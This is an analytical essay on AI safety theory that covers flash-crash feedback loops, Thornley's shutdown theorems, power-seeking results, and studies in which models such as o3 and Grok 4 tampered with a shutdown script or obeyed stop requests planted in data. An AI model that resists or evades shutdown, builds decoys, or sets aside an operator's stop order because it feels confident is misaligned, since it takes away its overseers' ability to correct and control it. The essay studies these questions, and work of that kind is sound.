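In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in a little over half an hour. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the US stock and futures market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC. According to the quoted passages, a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it already held. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program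 aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however long it took.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first to buy these contracts. So were arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold the corresponding shares and funds, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. As buyers became scarce, the high-frequency traders sold their holdings. Kirilenko and colleagues found that they sold aggressively, taking the last contracts on offer at the best price, which pushed the price down faster. Trading volume per minute during the episode was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

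The fund's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, so heavier trading made it sell faster. If 10,000 contracts traded in one minute, its target for the next was 900, and if 80,000 traded, it was 7,200. Two high-frequency traders passing a contract back and forth add to the volume with each trade, without bringing in a new buyer.

A simplified model shows how much this depends on the other traders. Suppose they would trade $B$ contracts a minute anyway, and that each contract the program sells leads them to trade $k$ more among themselves. If the program sells $q_n$ contracts in minute $n$, it sells

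$$q_{n+1} = 0.09\,\bigl[B + (1+k)\,q_n\bigr]$$

in the next. If nobody reacts ($k = 0$), sales settle at about 10% of $B$. With $k = 5$ they settle at nearly 20%. Once $k$ is above about 10, each minute's sales are larger than the last, and the selling speeds up until the order is complete or the buyers run out. The fund's programmers chose the 9%, but $k$ depended on programs that belonged to other firms.

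By 2:45 p.m. the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts, less than half of what its operator had authorized. The E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. Buyers' standing orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. CME Group, which runs the exchange, reports that several traders then sold 1,100 contracts between them, which pushed the price down 12.75 points, a little over 1%, in about half a second.

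That drop triggered an automatic safeguard that stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. The pause gave buyers time to place orders while no program could respond to another program's trades, though it left the fund's order and everyone's software unchanged. It also worked without anyone having to identify the cause, whereas Knight's router kept trading while staff tried to find out what was wrong.

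The pause stopped the E-mini's fall, but some stocks kept falling. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price falls to a chosen level, and the falling market triggered these orders when there were few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices had returned to normal by 3:08.

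The selling program was only one cause of the damage. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit" and that bad economic news from Europe had unsettled markets all day. On a calmer afternoon, the same program might have sold its 75,000 contracts without much trouble. Its potential harm is therefore harder to estimate, because it also depends on the state of the market.

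### Does the claim about fixed rules survive?

The argument's first premise was that a fixed rule can do no worse than the worst outcome its outputs can bring about. In these cases, an estimate of harm is too low if it counts only one order, one infected machine or 75,000 contracts as the outputs. The premise holds if the estimate covers reachable authority, which includes copies the system makes and other systems it triggers.

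The formula for the reachable set can account for all of this, but it is easy to fill in wrongly. For Knight's router, the set $U$ of possible output sequences has to include sequences of millions of orders. For Slammer, $U$ has to include the outputs of every copy that could exist. For the flash crash, $w_t$, the term for everything outside the system, has to include other traders' responses to the program's last trade. If an analyst treats $w_t$ like gusts of wind, which don't depend on what the autopilot does, those responses are left out and the reachable set is too small.

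This defence of the premise may look too easy, because whatever a system has done, it evidently could do. Saying after the event that Knight's router had the reachable authority to lose $460 million predicts nothing, since the same could have been said of a loss of $4 million or $40 billion. If no accident could contradict the claim, it is empty and does not help an engineer decide what to connect a program to.

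The claim can be tested only if someone commits to an estimate before the system runs, which an accident could then exceed. Boeing's figure of 2.5 degrees was such an estimate, and it failed because it covered only a single activation. If careful estimates kept failing because analysts had not allowed for the software's capability, that would be evidence against the premise itself.

### Estimating reach before an accident

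The exact reachable set $R$ is usually too hard to calculate, so an analyst can instead calculate a larger set $\bar R$ that certainly contains $R$ and is simpler to describe. The analyst assumes that the program always produces its most harmful output, that every connection works, and that a limit counts only if something outside the program enforces it. If the worst state in $\bar R$ is tolerable, so is the worst state in $R$. If it isn't, the system may still be safe, but the analyst hasn't shown that it is. Miller and Shapiro's analysis of file access is conservative in the same way.

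The most an order router can trade before it is disconnected is its largest order multiplied by the number of orders it sends per second and the number of seconds it takes to disconnect it. Knight could have measured the speed on a test system, but it could not have estimated the time because, according to the SEC, its staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without that estimate or an enforced limit on the total, the only defensible estimate of the loss was as much as the exchanges would let the router trade, which is a good reason to install a limit.

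Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. When it reviewed its risk controls, it never considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

For a program that copies itself, the analyst needs to estimate how many machines could run a copy, what one copy can do, and how quickly copies appear. None of these estimates requires a live outbreak. Moore and colleagues mention that three members of the team that measured Slammer had predicted worms of its speed on theoretical grounds before it appeared. They could not have known when it would appear or which flaw it would exploit, but estimating a worm's reach doesn't require knowing either.

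Coupling is much harder to estimate. A firm can replay its selling program against a record of past trading, but the traders in a recording do not react to the new orders, so the test cannot measure coupling. Simulated traders do react, but only in the ways their programmers thought of. Rival firms also keep their programs secret and change them often, so a value of $k$ measured in March may be wrong by May. An operator can still interrupt a chain of reactions from outside without knowing how far it would go, as happened with the five-second pause. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend wider use of short trading pauses for this reason.

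An estimate can also be so pessimistic that it becomes useless. Almost any computer on the internet is linked to a bank or a power station through some chain of connections. An analyst who counts everything at the end of such a chain as reachable will give a weather app and an order router the same catastrophic bound. To rule out a route, the analyst needs evidence, such as a missing connection or an enforced limit that someone has tested. If the worst case is much worse without the untested safeguards than with them, much depends on safeguards that may not work.

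Defining authority as reachable authority makes it depend on capability for some systems, because it includes access that a system finds for itself, and better systems find more. Slammer's author programmed it to exploit only one flaw, so its reach depended on how many machines had that flaw. A program that could discover new flaws could reach more machines, and to estimate its reach an analyst would need to know how good it was at discovering them. The claim that the bound doesn't depend on capability therefore holds for programs that only repeat what their designers wrote, but it is doubtful for programs that can search for new routes.

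### A lethal actuator needs no skill

A single system can have a catastrophic worst case even without copies or other systems. Suppose an engineer connects a float switch to the floodgates of a dam above a town, so that the gates open fully whenever the float is high. The rule is as simple as the heater's, but if the float sticks in the high position, the gates open and the water may drown thousands of people. A program that launches a nuclear missile whenever a radar alarm goes off would be no more sophisticated, and its worst case is a nuclear war.

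These devices have almost no capability, yet they can do far more harm than a much more capable chess program that can only display its moves on a screen. A low capability score is therefore no evidence that a system is safe to connect to something dangerous.

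## Why might resistance to correction grow with capability and foresight?

The argument's second premise, that resistance to correction grows with capability and foresight, applies only to systems that have an objective. The float switch at the dam has no objective that unplugging it could frustrate.

### Staying on as a means to other ends

Omohundro had set out the reasoning behind his chess robot by 2008, in *The Basic AI Drives*. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a general version, the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Bostrom calls a means convergent if it would improve an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such means. Money is a convergent means for people, and staying switched on would be one for machines.

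Thorstad (2026) objects to that inference in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent may also have several goals, and staying on could help with one but conflict with another, such as doing what its operator wants. We therefore can't predict that an agent will pursue something just because it would help with one of its goals.

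Nate Soares and co-authors set out four conditions for corrigibility in 2015, which Thorstad (2026) lists in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves its programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. The heater never resists its owner, but it isn't corrigible by this standard because it will never repair its own off-switch.

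Resistance can also start before anyone gives an order. *Human Control* (2023) models shutdown as a sequence in which the agent acts, a human either orders it to stop or doesn't, and the agent then decides whether to obey. An agent can keep running by disobeying the order, or by acting at the start to make sure that no order comes. Preventing the order usually takes more skill, because it involves predicting and influencing a person.

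### What interfering gains and what it costs

A small model shows how foresight and capability enter. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of reward at every step while it runs, and nothing once its operator stops it. It counts a reward one step away as worth $g$ times an immediate one, a reward two steps away as worth $g^2$, and so on, with $g$ between 0 and 1. If it keeps running, its future rewards are worth

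$$g + g^2 + g^3 + \dots = \frac{g}{1-g}.$$

The operator may stop the agent after the current step. By interfering, the agent can lower the chance of this by $d$, at a cost of $c$. Interfering pays if

$$d\,\frac{g}{1-g} > c.$$

| Agent | $g$ | $d$ | $c$ | Gain from interfering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 0.9 | 0.5 | 20 | 4.5 | complies |
| Far-sighted | 0.99 | 0.5 | 20 | 49.5 | interferes |
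| Short-sighted but abler | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5 | 8.1 | interferes |

The far-sighted agent has no better method of interfering than the first agent, but it gives later rewards more weight. The abler agent is as short-sighted as the first, and interferes because its method is more reliable and sacrifices less reward. Rearranging the inequality shows that interfering is worthwhile only if $g > c/(c+d)$. With the first agent's method, $g$ must be above about 0.976, while with the abler agent's method 0.85 is enough. An agent with $g = 0$ never gives up reward to interfere, however able it is.

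An agent has no reason to resist a shutdown it doesn't foresee. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. We can be fairly confident that MuZero doesn't know that people could shut it down, and that it couldn't prevent them. Getting better at chess would change neither fact, so the relevant capability is skill at dealing with operators and off-switches, which a system can lack while excelling at its task.

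The end of a task also limits the gain. If an agent has $n$ steps of work left and no reason to keep running afterward, it gains only $d \times n$ by interfering, even without discounting. With $d = 0.5$ and $c = 20$, interfering is worthwhile only if more than 40 steps remain. Long projects therefore give an agent more reason to resist than short tasks do.

### Thornley's three theorems

The model assumes that the agent adds up rewards in a particular way and does better by continuing to run. Thornley's more general theorems describe agents by their preferences. He uses "prefer" to mean only that an agent acts as if it had a preference.

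The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press, and 90% if it tries to cause one. An agent that prefers the outcome without a press will then reliably try to prevent it, and one that prefers the outcome with a press will reliably try to cause it.

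The proof makes six assumptions about the agent. Its preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options are available. It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better, and it doesn't mind moving probability between outcomes it ranks equally. It thinks at least one step ahead. It is indifferent to whether it has tried to tamper with the button, if everything else stays the same.

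An agent with no preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed would have no reason to tamper with it, but the second theorem suggests that useful agents will seldom lack such a preference. The theorem assumes *completeness*, meaning that of any two options, the agent either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. Thornley imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts. It can have a short run or a long run, each yielding zero to five facts, and it prefers more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. If it ranks a short run with three facts equal to a long run with two, it must prefer a short run with four facts to that long run. Each long run can therefore equal at most one short run, so the agent can be neutral in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference about when it shuts down.

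The third theorem is about patience. Write $\langle i, j\rangle$ for a course of events in which the agent achieves $i$ now and $j$ later, and $\langle i, \text{stop}\rangle$ for one in which it achieves $i$ and then shuts down. In a simplified two-step version, an agent counts as patient if, for some amounts $e$, $k$ and $l$,

$$\langle i-e,\; j+ke\rangle \succ \langle i,\; j\rangle \succ \langle i+e,\; j-le\rangle,$$

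where $\succ$ means "is preferred to". In words, the agent would give up $e$ now for $ke$ later, and would refuse $e$ now if it cost $le$ later. By completeness, the agent either ranks $\langle i, j\rangle$ at least as high as $\langle i, \text{stop}\rangle$ or prefers $\langle i, \text{stop}\rangle$. If it ranks carrying on at least as high, transitivity gives

$$\langle i-e,\; j+ke\rangle \succ \langle i,\; \text{stop}\rangle,$$

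so it would sacrifice $e$ now to avoid the shutdown. If it prefers to stop, transitivity gives

$$\langle i,\; \text{stop}\rangle \succ \langle i+e,\; j-le\rangle,$$

so it would forgo $e$ to bring the shutdown about. A more patient agent needs a smaller later gain for each unit it gives up, so for the same later stakes it will sacrifice more.

Thornley's fact-finder example shows that an agent can resist shutdown with only modest patience, no more than most people would require when hiring a researcher. Suppose the agent prefers discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. It will then give up the 50 facts and use the resources it would have used to find them to delay shutdown, so that it can find the 101.

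The theorem implies that a patient agent will sometimes sacrifice something it values to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed. Depending on its preferences, the agent may want to cause the press or prevent it, so the theorem doesn't show that it will want to stay on. It also doesn't show that the agent will find a way to influence the button, or that the sacrifice required will be small enough for the agent to accept.

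### Raising the price

Developers could train agents to be impatient by rewarding early results more than late ones, but Thornley points out that this makes them less useful. He concludes that the approach depends on whether people can ensure that a useful agent would actually lose more by tampering than it would gain. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which treats interruptible AI as a governance problem, also singles out this condition. In the model's notation, engineers must keep $c$ above $d\,g/(1-g)$. A more capable agent finds methods with a lower $c$ and a higher $d$, so a safeguard that deterred tampering last year may no longer do so.

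Training an aversion to tampering would break the sixth assumption of the first theorem and add a penalty, $p$, to the right-hand side of the inequality. With $p = 40$, the far-sighted agent in the table would comply, because its gain of 49.5 from interfering is less than 60. An agent with $g = 0.999$ would still interfere, because it would gain 499.5. Thornley similarly worries that an aversion strong enough for every situation in training might not be strong enough for a far better opportunity later. The agent might also learn to avoid only the methods that its trainers penalised. If they punished it for blocking someone's way to the button, it could still argue misleadingly against pressing the button, or build a decoy.

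*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires that blocking always be the worse choice for an agent ordered to shut down. Non-Archimedean utilities are one way to achieve this, because with them no amount of one good can make up for a loss of another. Such an aversion to blocking would hold however large $g$ became, but the worry about exactly what the agent had learned to avoid would remain.

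Another approach is to give up completeness. Thornley and others have trained simple agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. In one grid world that Thorstad describes, an agent collects coins, and pressing a button gives it three extra steps. Ordinary training teaches it to press the button and collect more coins. The specially trained agent chooses at random whether to press, and collects as many coins as it can either way. Thorstad objects that this agent performs worse whenever a longer run would do more good, and that the loss grows without limit as the number of extra coins increases.

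His main objection is that the theorems leave out how a request to stop could change an agent's preferences. The first theorem describes those preferences when nobody has made such a request. His dog, for example, would rather eat the disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when he tells it to. Similarly, an agent that cares about human wishes need not be indifferent between complying and tampering once someone has asked it to stop. The request is also evidence that carrying on would do harm.

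Thorstad disputes the claim that agents would resist correction even when carrying on would destroy humanity's future. He says such an agent would have to be badly confused about human wishes or care very little about them. The premise examined here is weaker, because an agent that sometimes puts off an ordinary order to stop is already resisting correction. Thornley's doubts about training are enough to make that plausible, though they don't show how often it would happen.

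### How many objectives favour staying on?

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) keep the agent's surroundings fixed and ask how many objectives would make staying switched on the best choice. They use *Markov decision processes*, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions, and a *reward function* gives a reward for each state. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest possible discounted total reward. They reshuffle a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way. A choice "tends" to be optimal if it is best for at least as many reshufflings as the alternative.

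Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a corridor. From the corridor it must go on to one of nine rooms, and it can stay in any of them forever. Each state gets a random reward between 0 and 1. With $g$ at 0, the robot considers only the reward of the next state, so switching off beats entering the corridor half the time. With $g$ at 1, only the long-run average counts, so switching off is best only if it has a higher reward than all nine rooms, which happens one time in ten. Foresight alone makes shutdown much less likely to be the best choice, since the surroundings and the range of possible objectives are the same in both cases.

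Turner and colleagues define a state's *power* as the average reward an optimal agent could go on to collect from it, across many possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-g}{g}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[V^*(s) - R(s)\bigr].$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the highest discounted total that the agent can earn from state $s$, $R(s)$ is the reward for the state itself, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over reward functions. In the example, as $g$ approaches 1, the off state's power is 0.5, the average of one random draw, and the corridor's is 0.9, the average of the best of nine draws. An agent that stays on seeks power in this sense, but it need not want control over anyone.

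The paper's most widely applicable theorem holds at $g = 1$ and implies that optimal policies tend to avoid a shutdown state that the agent can never leave, if there are other states in which it could remain. The paper also has results for every value of $g$, but these require the states reachable through one choice to contain an exact copy of those reachable through the other, a condition that is hard to satisfy.

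An appendix accounts for capability by measuring power for agents that don't know the optimal policy. In its example, an agent can reach five final states, but it can reach two of them only by finding one particular action among an astronomically large number. If rewards are random between 0 and 1, an agent that acts blindly can expect 0.5. One that knows how to reach three of the final states can expect 0.75, and one that knows how to reach all five can expect about 0.83. If being switched off were worth 0.5 on average, the blind agent would lose nothing by it and the most capable agent would lose the most. Capability can therefore increase both what an agent stands to lose from being switched off and its ability to prevent that loss.

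A choice that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. Another appendix describes a fork where one path leads to a power of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, yet the path with less power is optimal twice as often. The paper cautions that its results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

### What counting objectives leaves out

Thorstad objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting states. He replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as ones in which it counts sheep. Suppose Dreamland has 99 rooms and the robot's corridor still has nine. The best of the 108 rooms is then in Dreamland for about 92% of objectives, so most objectives favour going there. If that prediction is right, designers have an easy way to make agents retire. If it is wrong because an agent would treat all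 the sheep-counting rooms as much the same, then the number of states doesn't predict what agents will do, which also weakens the original result about shutdown.

He also points out that an agent pursues its own objective, regardless of what the reshuffled versions would favour. Counting objectives would predict behaviour if designers picked them at random, but they don't. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that one without bad incentives may be hard to find.

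The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has studied the same tendency with formal methods. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds that superintelligent agents may favour choices that preserve their options, but he argues that this bias is weaker than it sounds, because an agent can prefer to keep options open without trying to make them as secure as possible. Disempowering people might even reduce the agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. An agent with only a slight preference for staying on might accept shutdown if resisting had any downside.

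The counting results are still a reason to doubt that an objective is safe just because it never mentions survival. They can't be used to estimate the probability that a particular system will resist.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

Turner and colleagues say that learned policies are rarely optimal, even when they are superhuman. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies.

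Thorstad examines another attempt, made in 2023 by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. They consider a trained agent in a situation unlike any in its training. For any reward function that makes shutdown the best choice there, they swap the reward for being off with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent gives enough weight to future rewards, shutdown is no longer best under the new function. Both functions fit the agent's training equally well, and Krakovna and Kramár assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any function that fits. If there are many such states, then, only a small share of the possible reward functions favour shutdown.

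Thorstad rejects the assumption that every untrained response is equally likely. He argues that a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one. Modern systems generalise from their training, so one that has learned to honour requests to stop may honour them in new situations. This is a good objection, but a habit of overcoming obstacles could generalise in the same way.

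*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) examines whether an agent that shuts down will still do so in slightly different surroundings. Near-optimal agents usually will. Suppose every policy within some distance of optimal shuts down within an average of $N$ steps. If the surroundings then change by a small enough amount, policies within half that distance of optimal still shut down in fewer than $N+1$ steps on average.

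The exception is "playing dead". A small change can create a state that closely resembles shutdown but from which the agent can return. The agent may enter that state instead of shutting down, and its safety then disappears at once. The analysis also covers language models, whose behaviour needn't maximise any reward, and places a limit on how fast their probability of not shutting down can rise as the inputs change. Whether an agent resists can depend on what it learned and how far its surroundings have changed, even if its capability stays the same.

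### When the agent may be wrong

Some simple numbers for the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and co-authors show when a robot that wants what is good for the human should let the human decide. Suppose an action would be worth 10 to the human if it is good and −10 if it is bad. The robot believes with probability $p$ that it is good. The human judges correctly with probability $q$, and switches the robot off if the action seems bad. Acting at once has an expected value of

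$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10.$$

If the robot waits, a good action goes ahead when the human judges correctly, and a bad one when the human judges wrongly. Waiting is therefore worth

$$10pq - 10(1-p)(1-q) = 10(p+q-1).$$

The difference in favour of waiting is $10(q-p)$. The robot should defer only while it thinks the human's judgement is more reliable than its own. With a human who is right 90% of the time, the values are:

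| Robot's confidence $p$ | Act at once | Let the human decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 |

The robot defers less as it becomes more confident, and at 95% confidence it acts without waiting for the human. If that confidence is justified, the human does slightly better than if the robot had waited. If the robot is 95% confident but right only 60% of the time, acting at once is actually worth 2, while waiting would have been worth 5. Growing capability therefore reduces deference even in a robot whose only goal is the human's good, and how much that matters depends on whether its confidence has grown faster than its accuracy.

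The same numbers can be used to test Thorstad's point that an order to stop is evidence. If the human says no, a robot that was 80% sure the action was good should, by Bayes' rule, lower that to 31% and stop. A robot that was 95% sure should lower it only to 68%, so on these payoffs it would carry on. If the harm from a bad action were 1,000 instead of 10, even this robot should stop. That supports Thorstad in the catastrophic cases that concern him, provided the robot understands the size of the harm and cares about it. In everyday cases, where a mistaken stop does about as much harm as a mistaken action, a confident robot could have reason to ignore the order.

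Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, argues that relying on an AI to defer to people works well only if they can tell when it should be off and act on that judgement. They may find the system hard to assess, or be reluctant to give up its benefits.

### An agent whose goal is to be off

Conitzer himself proposes making shutdown the AI's primary goal, with a secondary goal, such as being helpful, to pursue if it can't shut itself down. The AI would run inside two nested sandboxes (restricted software environments). The outer one would be as strong as possible, but the inner one would be deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying capability could break out and reach an off-switch just outside. For example, the designers could create a web page that opens the inner sandbox when the AI visits it. An AI that gained unrestricted internet access would then visit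 the page and switch itself off.

In the discounting model, this amounts to changing a sign. Gunter and colleagues describe an earlier design by Martin and co-authors in which every state except shutdown has a negative reward. Suppose an agent loses 1 unit at each step while it runs and nothing once it is off. Raising its chance of being stopped by 0.5 is worth 4.5 if $g = 0.9$, and 49.5 if $g = 0.99$. At a cost of 20, the short-sighted agent carries on working and the far-sighted one pays to be switched off. If $v$ is the reward per step of running, the gain from preventing a stop is

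$$d\,v\,\frac{g}{1-g}.$$

Foresight and capability increase the magnitude of this number, but its sign is that of $v$, which the objective determines. Resistance therefore grows with capability only in agents whose objective already favours staying on. A more capable agent with a negative $v$ will seek shutdown more effectively, and if $v = 0$, greater capability makes no difference.

A goal that favours shutdown can still lead to harm. Conitzer mentions an AI that shuts itself down by blowing up the world, and one that first creates other powerful systems to make sure it stays off. He tries to state conditions under which the design would be safe. For every dangerous level of capability, there must be a lower level that is enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test a system between those two levels before building a stronger one, the tested system must press the shutdown switch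 at once, and the developers must then stop building stronger systems. He calls these assumptions "rather strong". Developers might instead respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox to get their product working again.

The AI also may not have the objective its designers chose. Conitzer warns that if earlier training has taught it to complete every task, it might delay its own shutdown until it has finished its secondary task, perhaps making major changes in the world along the way.

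## Do more capable AI systems resist being stopped more often?

Several research groups have tested the second premise by giving a language model a task and telling it to stop before it finishes. If the premise is right, more capable models should try to carry on more often, and should succeed more often when they try.

### A shutdown notice in the middle of a maths test

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish reported one of these experiments in 2025 and published it in 2026. As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, each model saw a message that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems, which some models did by tampering with the shutdown mechanism.

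The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95% of runs, which is consistent with more capable systems resisting more often. But the score combines willingness to resist with the skill to succeed, because a weaker model that tried to disable the script and failed would have counted the same as one that obeyed.

An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% of runs for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the researchers made clear that the instruction applied even if it interrupted the task, but fell to 2% when they gave it priority over "literally any other instruction". The three models had behaved much alike without the first instruction, but differed by as much as 72 points with it. Capability is unlikely to explain a gap that size between three leading models, though differences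 in training might.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, replied in 2025 that the models had received conflicting orders and that it was unclear which took priority. They told three models, not including Grok 4, that the shutdown took priority and that the way to comply was to keep requesting the next problem. Resistance disappeared, even when they added that a newer model would replace the one being shut down. In another version, they kept the original wording but sent the shutdown order only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time.

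This is good evidence against a general drive to survive, but weaker evidence against the second premise, which doesn't require such a drive. A model that evades the script because a shutdown would leave its maths unfinished is resisting correction for the reason the premise gives, and once the maths is finished, it no longer has that reason to resist. The reply does show that a clear instruction can outweigh that reason, at least in these models, but operators can only write such an instruction for conflicts they have thought of.

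Thorstad gives four cautions against drawing conclusions about catastrophe from this work. The maths test involved no significant harm, and it was one study of one task. Most of the resistance came from Grok 4, and he thinks most of the results for the other twelve models might count as evidence against widespread resistance. Clearer instructions also weaken the effect. The absence of harm matters less here, because the premise covers ordinary orders to stop as well as catastrophic ones. Grok 4 stands out only when the models are instructed to allow shutdown, since o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often without that instruction. The reliance on one task is the most serious problem for this question, because three high scores on it, two of them from the same developer's models, can't establish a trend.

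### 63,000 requests to stop

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to turn almost any task into a shutdown test. The researchers cut off a recording of an agent at work, insert a request to stop, and ask the model under test to respond. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, carry on working, or first check who sent the request. To allow this check, the researchers sign each request with a secret key and tell the agent beforehand how to recognise that key. A controller program then checks whether the signature is the operator's.

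The tests used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (reported faults in real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (hard jobs done by typing commands) and SWE-chat (records of developers working with a coding agent). Combining these with seven models, six kinds of request and ten interruption points gave 63,000 tests. The requests were a plain "Stop now, please", an emergency halt from a human overseer, and messages about a production incident, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task, or the agent having used 95% of its token budget (the amount of text it may process).

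Models postponed stopping, refused to stop or carried on working in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The highest rate, 11.7%, came from Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small open model with 27 billion parameters, on Terminal-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 1.1% on both SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench and had no recorded non-compliance on SWE-chat. The high rate from a fairly small model suggests that capability is not the main cause of resistance.

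These rates leave out empty or garbled replies, in which the model neither stopped properly nor did any work. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave such replies in 20% of its Terminal-Bench tests, more than twice as often as it was non-compliant. These replies aren't resistance, and they should become rarer as models improve, so any measure that includes them will tend to make capable models look more obedient.

Non-compliance on SWE-bench also depended on when the request arrived, rising from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2% in the last. The previous section's model implies the opposite pattern, because its agent earned one unit of reward at every step and so had least to lose near the end of a task. The rise would make sense if the reward came only on completion. With $g = 0.9$, a reward 20 steps away is worth 12% of its full value and one 2 steps away is worth 81%, so a short-sighted agent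 has the strongest reason to carry on when it has almost finished. Replies claiming that the work was nearly done also became more common towards the end, which fits this explanation.

Terminal-Bench doesn't fit this explanation. The overall rate there peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end. Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because objections that the request looked suspicious became less common.

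### Doubt about the sender

Agents have good reason to be suspicious of messages telling them to stop. The files and web pages they read may contain instructions planted by a stranger, and anyone can halt an agent that obeys every such message. Before adding the signature check, Biyani and colleagues ran the same six requests as plain, unsigned text. They also hid 32 stop requests per model in data that the agent read during its work, which it should not have obeyed. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results.

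| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check | Obeyed a planted request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

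The figures for "did not stop" include replies that made no decision. The researchers counted those replies as failures only in the runs without a check, so their comparison for Fable 5, from 0% to 23%, overstates the change. Counting them as failures in both sets of runs gives a rise from 6.1% to 23%. DeepSeek's result differs from the others, and most of its failures when the check was available were empty or garbled replies.

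A simple calculation shows why an agent that can't check the sender faces a trade-off. Suppose it puts the probability that a request is genuine at $\pi$. Ignoring a genuine request would do harm $a$, and obeying a fake one would do harm $b$. Stopping then does less expected harm if

$$\pi a > (1-\pi)\,b, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \pi > \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

If ignoring a real stop order is nine times as bad as obeying a fake one, the agent should stop whenever $\pi$, the probability that the order is real, is above 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should stop only above 50%. But when real and fake orders look the same, $\pi$ is the same for both, so the agent will obey both or ignore both. Changing the threshold only exchanges one mistake for the other. A reliable signature check lets the agent tell the orders apart by moving $\pi$ close to 1 for real ones and close to 0 for fakes.

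If a shutdown would keep an agent from achieving its objective, checking the signature should make the agent less likely to comply. Confirming that the order is real makes the shutdown more certain, which gives the agent more reason to interfere. Verification should therefore reduce non-compliance caused by doubt, but not non-compliance meant to protect an objective.

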